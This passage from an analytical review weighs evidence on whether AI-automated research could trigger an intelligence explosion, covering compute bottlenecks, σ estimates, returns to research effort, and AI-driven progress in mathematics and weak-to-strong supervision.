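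Other estimates of the speedup needed to double AI progress are much lower or much higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about fortyfold. If progress follows a simple power law in researchers' speed, making them another ten times faster would multiply progress by 2.7 on Redwood Research's figure and by only 1.5 on Anthropic's. The autumn reports of a twelvefold gain and a doubled pace, taken at face value, fall between the two estimates.

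The size of any final jump also depends on how much machine labour is available. If an hour of an OpenAI agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, then under Tadepalli's formula, 3.1 units of machine labour for each unit of human labour would be fully occupied once machines could do 76 per cent of the tasks. Automating the remaining 24 per cent would add nothing.

The leading companies could supply much more machine labour than that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an AI as good as the best human researchers cost no more to run than today's models. For a company with 2,000 researchers, the lowest figure is a thousand units of machine labour per person. At that ratio, and with σ at 0.5, going from automating nine-tenths of the tasks to automating all of them would multiply research output by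 about 11. Most of those computers now serve customers, so the company would have to decide that faster research was worth more than the sales it would lose. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### When computers are the scarce input

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how far these companies shifted from people to computers as computers became cheaper.

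They obtained two contradictory estimates of σ. When they measured raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means researchers could easily make up for scarce computers. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

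A simplified example shows how the same data can give both. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The ratio of computing to researchers has changed much more than the price, which gives a σ of 2. Now suppose the company's largest models have also become a hundred times bigger, so an experiment near their size needs a hundred times as much computing. Each such experiment now costs ten times as much, but the number per researcher has not changed, so σ is zero.

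Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can reliably predict full-size results from trials a thousandth of the size, the compute needed for full-size trials matters less. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion. AI systems doing research could ease the bottleneck if they were better than people at predicting full-size results from small trials.

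Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had a figure for the ratio of research to training computation only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio, one to three, to every company in every year. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

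The estimates differ enormously once machines replace researchers. The next table shows how research output changes if labour grows while the supply of computing for experiments stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
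| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

In the first two columns, removing people leaves a bottleneck, but moves it to the computers. Full automation could still save wages, but research would go at most twice as fast, no matter how many automated researchers there were. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power would prevent an explosion unless ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

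Evidence from OpenAI suggests that computing is already scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company moved its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems. In the following week, researchers used 59 per cent fewer chips for training and experiments with Astra-class models, but greater use of chips for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. But a company that has already paid for its chips will find some use for them, and the second-best experiments may have been much less valuable.

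OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but its researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly prevent a further acceleration in the coming year, but METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is not public.

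### Returns to research effort

Even if computing doesn't stop fully automated research, progress could still slow because new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with a number, r, which works like Tadepalli's rates of return: progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the third is entirely above 1.

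The review works out what these central estimates would mean after full automation. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If each further doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, progress would be ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. But training a leading model can take three months or more, and the third doubling would have to take only 2.6. To keep that pace, companies would need to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much shorter.

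The calculation also uses a generous value for the effect of extra researchers. It implies that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the effort only doubled the speed, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The estimates of r may also be too high because they come from years when computing grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

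In September 2026 the review concluded that the productivity gains from automated research had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. It also found no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest. Predicting what will happen once the last human steps are automated would require this data.

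### Mathematics and other work that machines can check

In mathematics, people can leave the slow work of checking proofs entirely to computers if the proofs are written in a suitable formal language. Suppose a model makes a thousand attempts at a problem and only one is right. If a mathematician needs a day to check each attempt, finding the right one could take several years, but a computer may need only hours. The model can then learn from its failures without waiting for a person to check them. Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast feedback, and they think AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

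Only some results in AI research are easy to check. An agent can quickly find out whether a change makes a small program faster, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model may require weeks on thousands of chips. If easy checking is what lets machines work without people, mathematics, where results are easier to check, should speed up more than AI research as a whole.

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm decides whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the algorithm shows that it need not.

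AI agents have also made progress on an open research question with very little human direction. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

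A test of the effect of removing people would give the same model the same problems with and without an expert directing it. Anthropic's account compares the agents with two researchers, not with the same agents under a researcher's direction. Comparing results from different years can't isolate the effect either, because models have become more capable and more independent at the same time.

In that project, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Mathematics has a further human step, because somebody has to work out what an answer means. Machines that write and check proofs could come to determine how fast the field advances if its output is solved problems, but if its output is what mathematicians understand, people will still determine the pace and will have more proofs to read.
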